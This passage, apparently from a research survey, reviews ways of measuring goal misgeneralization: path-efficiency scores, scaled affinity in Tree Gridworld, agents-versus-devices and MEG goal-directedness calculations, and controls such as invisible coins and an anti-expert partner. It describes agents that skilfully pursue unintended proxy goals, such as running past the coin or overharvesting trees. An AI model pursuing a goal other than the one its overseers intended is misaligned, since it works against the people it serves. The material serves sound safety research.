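| C | 30 steps | 60 steps | 0.50 |
| D | 16 steps | Never arrives | 0 |

The average is about 0.60. It combines a success rate of 75% with an average efficiency of 0.80 in the mazes where the mouse arrived, and it is better to report both figures. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an agent that takes perfect routes but succeeds half the time has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary. The first agent's skill may fail completely in some mazes, while the second agent is reliable but inefficient.

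Now suppose that the mouse failed to reach the corner in maze D because the cheese lay on a shortest route there, ten steps from the start, and eating it ended the episode. The SPL for the cheese is then 0.25, from one perfect route in four mazes, even though the mouse may have had no interest in the cheese. The corner score counts maze D as a failure, although the mouse was on a shortest route to the corner when the episode ended. Leaving out maze D raises the corner score to 0.80, but it is better to let the episode continue after the mouse touches the cheese, so that the experimenter can see where it goes next.

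Four mazes are also far too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of that 0.60 is about 0.23, and reducing it to 0.02 would take around 520 mazes with the same spread. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) explains that SPL is so noisy because an agent that takes nearly the same route every time can score almost 1 when it stops just inside the permitted distance and 0 when it stops just outside.

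### What counts as arriving

Anderson and colleagues require the agent to use a dedicated action to signal that it has finished, so that reaching the goal by accident does not count as success. The agents in CoinRun and the maze experiments have no such action, and touching the coin or the cheese ends the episode whether or not the agent was heading for it.

If reaching a target does not end the episode, the experimenter has to choose a rule for what counts as reaching it. The 2026 survey also defines an oracle success rate, which counts an episode as a success if the agent comes close enough to the goal at any moment. This rule is too generous for working out where an agent is going, because any square that the mouse always crosses on its way to the corner scores as well as the corner. Requiring the mouse to stay at the target for, say, ten steps would rule out squares that it only passes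 through.

SPL also depends on how the target is described. For tasks such as finding a chair, where a building may contain several, Batra and colleagues measure the shortest path to the nearest one. An agent that starts beside one chair and walks to a distant one therefore succeeds with a low SPL, whether it navigated badly or headed efficiently for that particular chair. The 60-step route in maze C is ambiguous in the same way. Before calling it clumsy, an experimenter should check whether it is a short route to something else followed by a short route to the corner.

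### Where path efficiency misleads

Batra and colleagues list several other faults of SPL, and the most serious for diagnosis is that all failures score the same. An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted distance scores 0, the same as one that never moves, even though the first has kept most of its skill. Anderson and colleagues suggest also reporting the agent's final distance to the goal, which would distinguish these two agents as long as it is measured along a walkable path and not in a straight line through walls. They also suggest counting contacts with obstacles.

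Turning on the spot does not lower SPL, even if an agent looks all the way round before each move. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that pauses do not lower it either, and that the shortest path is often not the fastest for a robot that has to slow down for tight corners. In Brown and Young's grid mazes, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so a confused agent can waste many steps without lengthening its path. Counting steps instead of distance fixes this. In CoinRun, however, waiting for an enemy to pass may be skilful, and a score based on time would penalize it.

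SPL also depends on the distance to the target. Three wasted steps reduce the score to 0.63 on a five-step route but only to 0.94 on a fifty-step route, so Batra and colleagues advise against comparing scores between datasets with different route lengths. The same problem can arise within a maze test because the cheese and the corner lie at different distances from the mouse. Comparing levels with equally long routes would solve this problem.

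Anderson and colleagues expect 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar environments and recommend calibrating it against human performance. For measuring retained competence, the agent's own training score is a more useful baseline. A corner score of 0.60 at test is a substantial loss if the agent scored 0.95 on training levels with equally long routes, but a negligible one if it scored 0.62.

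No goal-misgeneralization study appears to report SPL, although several come close. Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted the steps their agents took to reach an object, but did not divide that count by the length of the shortest route. Brown and Young penalized their agents by 0.1 for every step that did not reach the target, which gave them a strong incentive to be efficient, since any route of more than 11 steps had a negative return. But the preferences Brown and Young report do not account for route length.

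Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to measuring efficiency, because they calculate the best possible return from the length of the shortest path, and discounting lowers the return for slower routes. With a single reward at the target, a mouse that takes $p$ steps when the shortest path takes $\ell$ gets a fraction $\gamma^{\,p-\ell}$ of the best return, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The penalty for a detour therefore depends heavily on $\gamma$. If the mouse takes 60 steps instead of 30, it gets 97% of the best return when $\gamma=0.999$ but only 4% when $\gamma=0.9$. Its SPL is 0.5 in both cases. A return close to the maximum is thus weak evidence of efficient navigation when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

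A perfect SPL can show very little if the target is easy to reach. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so almost any agent that reaches the end has taken a route close to the shortest length. A policy that only moves right would have near-perfect efficiency whenever it survived, so SPL would add little to a count of how often the agent reaches the end. Mazes are more informative because they have wrong turns, but an efficient route to a fixed corner is still weaker evidence of skill than an efficient route to the moving dish in Cheese on a Dish.

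### Scores between two reference policies

An efficiency of 0.8 or a survival rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what an unskilled policy would get. A scaled score puts the agent between two reference policies:

$$\text{scaled score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{low reference}}{\text{high reference}-\text{low reference}}$$

The result is 0 if the agent does no better than the low reference and 1 if it matches the high one. This result depends on the choice of references and of what to count, as figures from Armstrong and colleagues illustrate.

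Armstrong and colleagues, most of whom worked for or with the company Aligned AI, trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, a crude policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50%. With the crude policy as the low reference (0) and a policy that gets every coin as the high reference (1), the trained agent's scaled score is 0.08. They also tested an agent that used Aligned AI's proprietary method to work out two possible goals, and a person then picked the right one. That agent got 71.70% of the coins. With it as the high reference, the first agent's score rises to 0.22, though its behaviour has not changed.

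Both figures measure how often the agent got the coin, but it was heading for the far end, so they don't show that it had lost its skills. The gap of 3.63 percentage points over the crude policy is too large to be chance variation between levels, and Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that it comes from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If so, the agent's skill at running slightly raised its score on a goal it was not pursuing. They did not report how often the agent reached the far end. Measuring its skill properly would require scaling that rate, with the crude policy as the low reference and an agent trained to reach the end as the high one.

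Reference policies worked better in Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields destroy monsters but earn no points. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, and then played 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters early in these longer episodes, which makes further shields useless. After that point, agents trained on 200-step episodes picked up shields about as often as a random policy, presumably by walking over them, while agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples. The random policy shows how many shields an agent would pick up by accident, so the excess is evidence that the agents trained on short episodes were going after shields and could still find them.

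### Skilled overharvesting in Tree Gridworld

Shah and colleagues used an explicit scaled score in Tree Gridworld, where an agent on a 10-by-10 grid gets a point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear faster when more are standing. With $n$ trees left out of a maximum of 10, the probability that a new one appears is

$$r=\max\!\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The probability of a tree growing back is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce so that they keep growing back.

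The agent in this experiment learns continuously, with no separate test phase. The distribution shift comes from its own chopping, which leaves fewer trees than it has experienced before. At first it acts at random and the grid usually holds 10 trees. Its reward rises as it learns to chop, then falls to almost nothing for a long period. Judged by reward alone, the agent seems to have learned a skill and then lost it.

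To see what had happened, Shah and colleagues measured the agent's affinity for trees at many points during training. They placed $n$ trees at random, let the agent act for 200 steps, and made every chopped tree grow back immediately. Overharvesting therefore had no cost, and the return depended only on how fast the agent chopped. They compared it with the average returns of a random policy and of a greedy one that always goes for trees:

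$$a_n=\frac{\rho_n^{\text{agent}}-\rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}}-\rho_n^{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if the random policy chopped 10 trees, the greedy policy 50 and the agent 40, the affinity would be 0.75. Shah and colleagues ran each policy 100 times for every number of trees from 1 to 10.

Around the time of the collapse, the agent had a noticeable affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. It had become good enough at chopping trees to clear the grid completely in most copies of the environment. Later, its affinity at one to three trees fell to nearly 0, and the number of trees and the reward recovered. By the end, its affinity was close to 0 with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven or more. The grid usually held between six and nine trees.

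That final pattern shows how affinity can mislead. Affinity combines skill and inclination, so an affinity of 0 could mean that the agent cannot find trees or that it is leaving them alone. With only three trees, the final agent scores no better at chopping than a random policy, but its high affinity at seven or more trees makes lost skill an unlikely explanation. A single scaled score would not have shown this, which is a good reason to measure affinity across a range of conditions.

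Affinity is less helpful for deciding whether the agent had the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues treat the collapse as goal misgeneralization because chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible had both fitted the agent's training until then. But the agent may also have lacked a skill the intended goal requires, which is judging when to hold back. Affinity measures how well the agent chops, so it can't show whether the agent could anticipate a shortage.

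The test conditions also differ somewhat from the training conditions. During ongoing training, the agent chops nearby trees first, so the remaining ones tend to be farther away than randomly placed trees. Affinity may therefore overstate how quickly the agent would reach the last few trees, although the cleared grids show that it did reach them.

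## Measuring whether behaviour forms a coherent plan

Path efficiency and affinity both require the experimenter to name a target. If nobody has thought of the right one, a skilled agent can score badly on every target tried. Another approach is to test whether the agent's moves fit together as steps towards some goal, without naming the goal. Behaviour is coherent in this sense if the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing some goal predicts its moves better than the hypothesis that it is following a fixed reaction rule, such as turning right at every wall.

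The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A falling stone does not need to be described as having a goal, because Newton's laws explain the curve of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is literally a reaction rule when it picks moves without searching ahead. But that rule is a huge list of numbers when written out, while "win at Go" takes a few words. The calculation compares descriptions, so a verdict of "agent" does not mean that the network plans internally.

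### The agents-and-devices calculation

Orseau and colleagues used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The observer sees only the triangle's path $\tau$ and weighs two explanations. Each is a mixture, meaning an average over many specific hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

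Here $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a possible reaction rule (a "device"), and $\eta$ is the prior weight of each.

A device chooses its move based on what is in the square directly ahead and which way it last moved. With six kinds of square and four directions, there are 24 contexts and so about 280 trillion fixed rules. The calculation also allows for random deviations from a rule and favours no rule in advance. If a path visits a context $n$ times and makes the same move each time, that context contributes a probability of $6/[(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)]$. The first visit divides the probability by 4, as a blind guess would, and later visits divide it by less because the rule has become predictable.

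The agent's goal is one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square. The agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is unknown, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. If the agent makes $T$ moves and each is the only best move for a goal, the path has a probability of $1/(T+1)$ under that goal.

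With even odds on the two explanations beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Among agents, the probability of each goal is proportional to $p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$, which yields an attributed goal without the experimenter having to guess one.

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each of which is the single best move towards the red balloon and wrong for the other three balloons. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. If all ten moves were to the right across empty squares, the device mixture gives the path a probability of 1/286, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is only 0.87. If the path instead passed through five contexts twice each, and the triangle responded the same way both times, the device mixture gives it 1/100,000, and the probability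 of an agent is 0.9996. A straight run is weak evidence of a goal because a simple rule would also produce it. CoinRun is therefore less informative than a maze for this measure, as it is for SPL.

Orseau and colleagues scored several paths as negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Agents | Devices | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
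| Running in circles | 37.5 | 18.0 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 45.6 | 20.1 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 72.0 | 83.5 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 144.1 | 141.6 | Device |

The fourth path would have an SPL of only 0.55, yet the agent explanation scores much better than the device explanation, so an inefficient route can still be coherent. In the last row, guessing each move at random would score 138.6, better than either mixture, so "device" there means only the less bad of two poor explanations.

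The method can also misclassify behaviour as having no goal when the goal has changed. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the fixed-goal agents scored 92.1 and the devices 64.5 (lower scores are better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3.

### A test on scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues count a low-scoring policy as goal-directed if, on average, the agent mixture predicts its paths better than the device mixture does. They checked the method in a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight and no switching.

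The comparison covers four kinds of path. In the first, a policy takes the shortest path to a fixed square that contains the goal. In the misgeneralizing case, the policy goes to that square although the goal has moved. In the capability failure, the policy has memorized one route but starts elsewhere, so it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the route. In the fourth, a robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

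| Path | Agents | Devices | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the gap within a row matters, since longer paths are less probable under any explanation. For the capability failure, the table's figures give

$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{e^{-72}}{e^{-72}+e^{-69}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3}}\approx 0.047$$

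This differs from the published 0.0674, probably because 72 and 69 are rounded. The true gap could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and a gap of 2.63 would give 0.0674. For the misgeneralizing path, the gap of 15.9 gives a probability of about 0.9999999, so rounding doesn't affect the conclusion.

The misgeneralizing and robust paths get the same agent probability, as they should, because both head efficiently for a square. Their rewards differ, and the probabilities over goals show which square the policy was heading for. One path may fit several possible goals, since the shortest route to a square is often also the start of the shortest route to squares beyond it. Using paths from different starting points reduces the number of possible goals.

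### How much the gridworld result supports

Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with a program they wrote, not with a trained network. The paths were also extreme cases, either perfect routes or random wandering. A network that has lost its skills may fail in a more orderly way, for instance by pushing against the same wall for 50 steps. The device mixture described above would give that behaviour a probability of about 1/23,400. If one of 400 possible goals is to be on that square, the agent mixture would give it about 1/20,400, because pushing against the wall is the only move that keeps the agent there. These probabilities are nearly equal, so the calculation could not distinguish a stuck agent from one that had reached its goal.

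The choice of devices also favoured the agent explanation. As in the original method, devices saw only the kind of square ahead of them, while the agents' best moves were computed from a full map. A rule such as "go up if you can, otherwise go right" would often lead to the upper right corner, but a device that sees only one neighbouring square cannot follow it. The test therefore shows that a goal predicts these paths better than rules based only on the square ahead, and some of the excluded rules might also have predicted them well.

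The comparison would still be unfair if devices could see their position. With equal weight on every rule, each newly visited square would divide the path's probability by 4, so a 20-step path would score 27.7 however simple the rule behind it was. A fairer prior would favour simple rules. Orseau and colleagues consider one that halves a device's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device whose program is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. They suggest also reducing the weight of programs that take longer to run, which would penalise planning again. Whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device thus depends on the observer's priors, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

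Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Their grid has at most 400 squares that could be goals. In CoinRun, a goal could involve any feature of the screen, and the observer would have to find the best way to play for each possible goal. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the mixtures for their CoinRun and maze agents. Their evidence that those agents pursue goals comes from watching them and from experiments that varied their surroundings.

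### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that drops the reaction rules and compares a goal with random choice. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a reward function $R$, they construct policies that pursue it with every possible level of competence and are otherwise as random as they can be. A number $\beta$ sets the competence: 0 means random moves, a large positive value means nearly optimal ones, and a negative value means that the policy avoids reward. MEG takes whichever of these policies best predicts the real one and measures its advantage over guessing among the $|A|$ available actions:

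$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor gives that move a probability of 80%. Its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for guessing 50/50, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

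A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. That score is reasonable as a measure of how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and it fits the earlier point that the sphere agent's reliably wrong order was evidence of skill. But a high score for the intended goal does not show that the agent pursues that goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than a random one.

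One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal area was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares long. The longer goal area is easier to reach, so more policies reach it by accident, and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent has that goal.

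A policy that acted randomly a tenth of the time had a MEG score of only 2.4 for the environment's reward. This is probably because MEG's model policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than harmless ones, while the random actions are just as frequent at the cliff's edge as elsewhere. So MEG can fall sharply while most of the agent's moves are still optimal, and a fall after a distribution shift would not measure how much skill the agent has lost.

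When the goal is unknown, MEG searches for the reward function that best predicts the policy. In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues represented the reward with a small neural network and adjusted it along with $\beta$. The policy with random slips now scored 26.1, because the search found a reward that fitted its behaviour better. With a single goal square, however, an optimal policy scored 34.3, lower than the 37.8 it gets on the true reward. The search evidently missed the best reward function, and the method guarantees only a lower bound.

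This search still needs limits, because if the reward could depend directly on the agent's actions, every policy that never acts at random would get the maximum score, just as a bottle cap perfectly maximizes "do what a bottle cap does". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting the reward to chosen variables, such as the agent's position, but the score may be misleadingly low if the experimenter leaves out the variable that matters. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible.

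MEG also depends on the situations a policy visits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. An experimenter would have to recalculate MEG on the test levels, and even then a difference from the training score might come from the new situations rather than the agent. MacDermott and colleagues left this problem to future work. They scored only optimal and deliberately degraded policies in a tiny grid.

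*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a related score, the intention quotient, which runs from 0 to 1 depending on how close a policy comes to optimally achieving or avoiding a given goal. It also measures agency, the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the goal under any policy. Low agency can indicate an easy goal. If the best policy reaches the end of a level 95% of the time and the worst reaches it 90% of the time, reaching the end is weak evidence that a policy was aiming for it.

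### A classifier that never names a goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid the search over goals. They generate one group of policies at random and another by drawing random reward functions and finding a near-optimal policy for each. They then train a classifier to tell the groups apart. If the groups are equally large and the classifier gives a new policy a probability $p$ of belonging to the reward-trained group, its goal-directedness is $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. A variant uses sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero in most situations, to pick out policies that look further ahead.

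The method averages over many possible rewards, so it can be applied without knowing the policy's goal. The classifier could support a finding of retained competence, but it cannot identify the proxy goal the policy is pursuing.

In toy environments with ten states, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, which optimized policies did less often. Xu and Rivera then used policies trained by reinforcement learning in Taxi, a standard simulation in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They changed 70 to 80 of each trained policy's 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of retained competence should detect this kind of damage, but the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as highly as the intact ones. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays where it is.

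They describe these generalization tests as inconclusive, partly because nobody has an independent measure of goal-directedness to check the classifier against. The failed test seems more informative for diagnosis, because a taxi that drives in circles should not get the same score as one that delivers its passenger, whatever the right definition of a goal is.

### Coherence in trained agents

More recent experiments measure coherence in trained systems with simpler scores. Brown and Young asked whether an agent's choices between objects fit a consistent ranking. They give each object a score and predict that the agent will choose A over B with probability

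$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then it should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that usually chose C over A would not fit any set of scores. The test is demanding because 24 scores have to account for 276 pairings, and training did not require the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen together.

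Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the agents chose consistently, but weaker evidence that they had a plan, since a rule such as "move towards whatever looks reddest" would also produce a consistent ranking.

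In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at individual moves instead. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid, asked it to reach a goal square, and measured the share of its moves that were optimal. That share fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. They point out that such failures may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Other researchers address this problem by conditioning the score on measured capabilities.

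Two of their tests help with this. In one, they reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which changes the required moves without making the task harder. None of these changes made a significant difference, though they probably would have if the model tended to go in one direction. In the other, they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The direction of the errors suggests a second influence on the model's behaviour, which counting the errors would not have shown. Over 97% of the moves in that test were optimal, though, so the 75% is based on few moves.

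An agent can also act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the language model's internal activity, and found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They interpret this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map. The result is only suggestive, because the figure was highest, at 88.4%, on fairly open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal and a wrong move can easily be optimal on a slightly different map. On the most maze-like grids it was 37.4%. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

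Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency across repeated attempts at the same task. They split a model's error into bias, which is the part that is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. Hägele and colleagues tested language models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the programming tasks, longer attempts had less consistent errors than shorter attempts at the same task, although success differed little between them. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures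 on harder tasks will look more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

An agent can fail consistently without pursuing a goal. An agent that gets stuck in the same corner every time has no variance, and neither does one that always runs past the coin to the end of the level. The same problem affects the programming results, where the score depends on which automated checks the model's code passes. If the code passes a check with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence for that check (variance divided by error) is $p$. A check that the model never passes therefore counts as a perfectly coherent failure, even if the model lacks the skill to pass it.

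## Controls for lost skills and lucky successes

An agent may fail in the same way every time simply because its skills have stopped working. Experimenters therefore add controls, extra runs that would come out differently if a particular rival explanation were true. Some controls test for lost skills. Others test for luck, since an agent that collects a few coins by accident can look as if it is still partly pursuing the intended goal.

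### Coins collected by accident

A randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the far end of a CoinRun level, so an agent that ignores coins will still collect some. Armstrong and colleagues' crude policy is a poor baseline for these accidental successes. It plays worse than a trained agent, so it probably dies before reaching some coins that a trained agent would collect by accident.

A better baseline is the same agent playing with an invisible coin. The coin still gives its reward on contact, but the screen doesn't show it, so the agent can only get it by accident.

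Shah and colleagues ran this control on agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level. For each test level, they picked a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid, which probably put many coins directly in a running agent's path. They used 10 training seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The average reward was nearly identical with the coin visible and invisible. With that many episodes, chance variation between levels would typically shift the difference by less than one percentage point, so even a fairly weak tendency to seek the coin should have been noticeable.

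Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent blind to the coin would miss it and reach the end of the level. Their real agents missed the coin and reached the end less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. This suggests that the coin still attracted them a little.

An agent is counted as misgeneralizing when it reaches the end of a level without the coin, so its misgeneralization rate can fall either because it gets the coin more often or because it dies more often. Suppose that with the coin hidden, an agent gets it in 40% of levels, reaches the end without it in 50%, and dies or gets stuck in 10%. If making the coin visible lowers the 50% to 45%, the agent may now be getting the coin in 45% of levels, or it may still be getting it in 40% and dying or getting stuck in 15%, perhaps because a coin in an unfamiliar place disrupts its play. Reporting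 all three outcomes for both conditions would show which.

Shah and colleagues compared coins collected and Langosco and colleagues compared misses, so both studies could be right even about the same agent. Shah and colleagues also used agents that had a memory and trained on about 100 million levels, while those of Langosco and colleagues had no memory and trained on 100,000.

Making the coin invisible controls only for luck. An agent killed by the first saw will score the same whether or not it can see the coin. If a skilled runner's score doesn't change, the runner may be failing to recognize the coin, or it may recognize the coin and run past it.

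### Breaking the agent on purpose

Experimenters can see what lost skills look like by corrupting an agent's observations without changing its network. This helps them tell whether an agent has lost its skills.

When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view, the agent got stuck and did nothing that looked coherent, although it coped well with obstacles when its view was normal. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison for CoinRun in their conference talk slides. They changed the contrast of the agent's input images and presented the result as a capability failure, alongside the skilled agent that ignores the coin.

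Neither illustration includes a failure rate, but the same method of distorting the agent's view could test the measures of skill. If survival per hazard measures retained competence, it should fall when the agent's view is distorted. Xu and Rivera's classifiers failed a similar check when they rated taxis that drove in loops about as highly as intact ones. Testing several levels of distortion would be more informative than testing one, because it would show how much damage a measure can miss.

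Deliberately breaking an agent shows only one way it can lose skills, and usually an extreme one. A real distribution shift might leave an agent able to run but slightly worse at judging jumps, and that agent would behave very differently from one stuck in a corner. A broken agent can also seem to be pursuing a goal in CoinRun, where even Cobbe and colleagues' masked policies often reached the coin.

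### Scoring far below random

A random policy usually serves as the bottom of the scale. An agent that scores far below it is probably not acting aimlessly. The best example is the agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced the agent. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues published a revised account in 2023, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. "Cultural transmission" here means gaining knowledge from another player and keeping it after that player leaves. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground and obstacles. It senses the landscape through a 14-by-14 grid of rays that detect what they hit and how far away it is.

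Each episode has a hidden circular order for the spheres, which the agent may follow in either direction. The first sphere it enters always gives a reward of 1. After that, each correct sphere gives 1 and each wrong one gives −1. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the sphere it just entered were its first. With $n$ spheres, a random guess at the order is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

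In training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent got no reward for following the bot, but following was a good way to find the order. The researchers measured how much the agent depended on the bot by comparing its scores with and without one:

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the bot's score, and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores when the bot is present throughout, absent, or present for only the first half. An agent that works out the order by itself gets a CT near 0 however well it plays, because its solo score cancels the others. An agent that follows the bot perfectly but remembers nothing gets 0.75, and one that also remembers the route gets 1. The trained agent reached 0.85 on new four-sphere tasks without obstacles.

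A second check relied on both directions around the circle being equally rewarding. The bot demonstrated one direction, and in 1,000 trials the agent never completed a correct circuit in the other. An agent that found the order on its own would have had no incentive to match the bot's direction.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent with the anti-expert, a partner that always goes to a wrong next sphere, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. They kept the partner present throughout and ran 100 random seeds for each type of partner. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far below a random policy.

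A policy that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1, because it rarely reaches a second sphere. Avoiding penalties is also easy. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that agents trained without an expert learned to stay away from the spheres and scored 0. The follower can collect a penalty only by crossing the terrain and entering another sphere, so a long run of penalties is evidence that it can still navigate.

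The size of the drop in score also matters, because an agent that moves well but ignores the order would lose points too. If it always goes to one of the other four spheres at random, and doubling back counts as a mistake, it loses about 0.2 points per sphere in the long run. Its expected score after 20 spheres is about −2.6, compared with −18 for an agent that makes every possible mistake. A score near −18 would therefore show both that the agent could navigate and that it was following the anti-expert.

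The original study included a milder version of the problem. In one episode, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. The agent must have been finding the spheres itself by then, so its skill went beyond staying close to another player.

It is less clear that the agent could have noticed the penalties and searched for the right order, as the designers wanted. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start. Agents trained in a small, flat world eventually learned to find the order by experiment, but this agent's tasks grew harder as it improved, and it remained dependent on the bot. It may therefore never have had the ability to search for an order, which the intended goal requires. If so, this case would not meet Shah and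 colleagues' stricter definition. A score below random cannot settle the question, because it shows only the skills that the agent used.

### Training other agents in the test conditions

Test conditions might also be too hard for any agent of the kind being tested. To check this, an experimenter can train a second agent with the same network design directly in those conditions.

Shah and colleagues did so in Monster Gridworld, where an agent collects apples and uses shields against monsters. The grid is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five of each. The agent sees the whole grid and can carry up to 10 shields. Monsters chase it and have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so it cannot reliably outrun them. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

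Agents trained for at least 3 billion steps on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with 10 seeds for each length. The best and worst seeds for each length were then dropped, and the remaining eight were tested on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

The agents trained on 200-step episodes switched to apples once the monsters were gone, which shows that such a network can learn to switch. Those trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically, although the test episodes were twice as long as their training episodes. A longer episode therefore does not by itself cause the problem seen in the agents trained on 25-step episodes, which had lacked experience without monsters.

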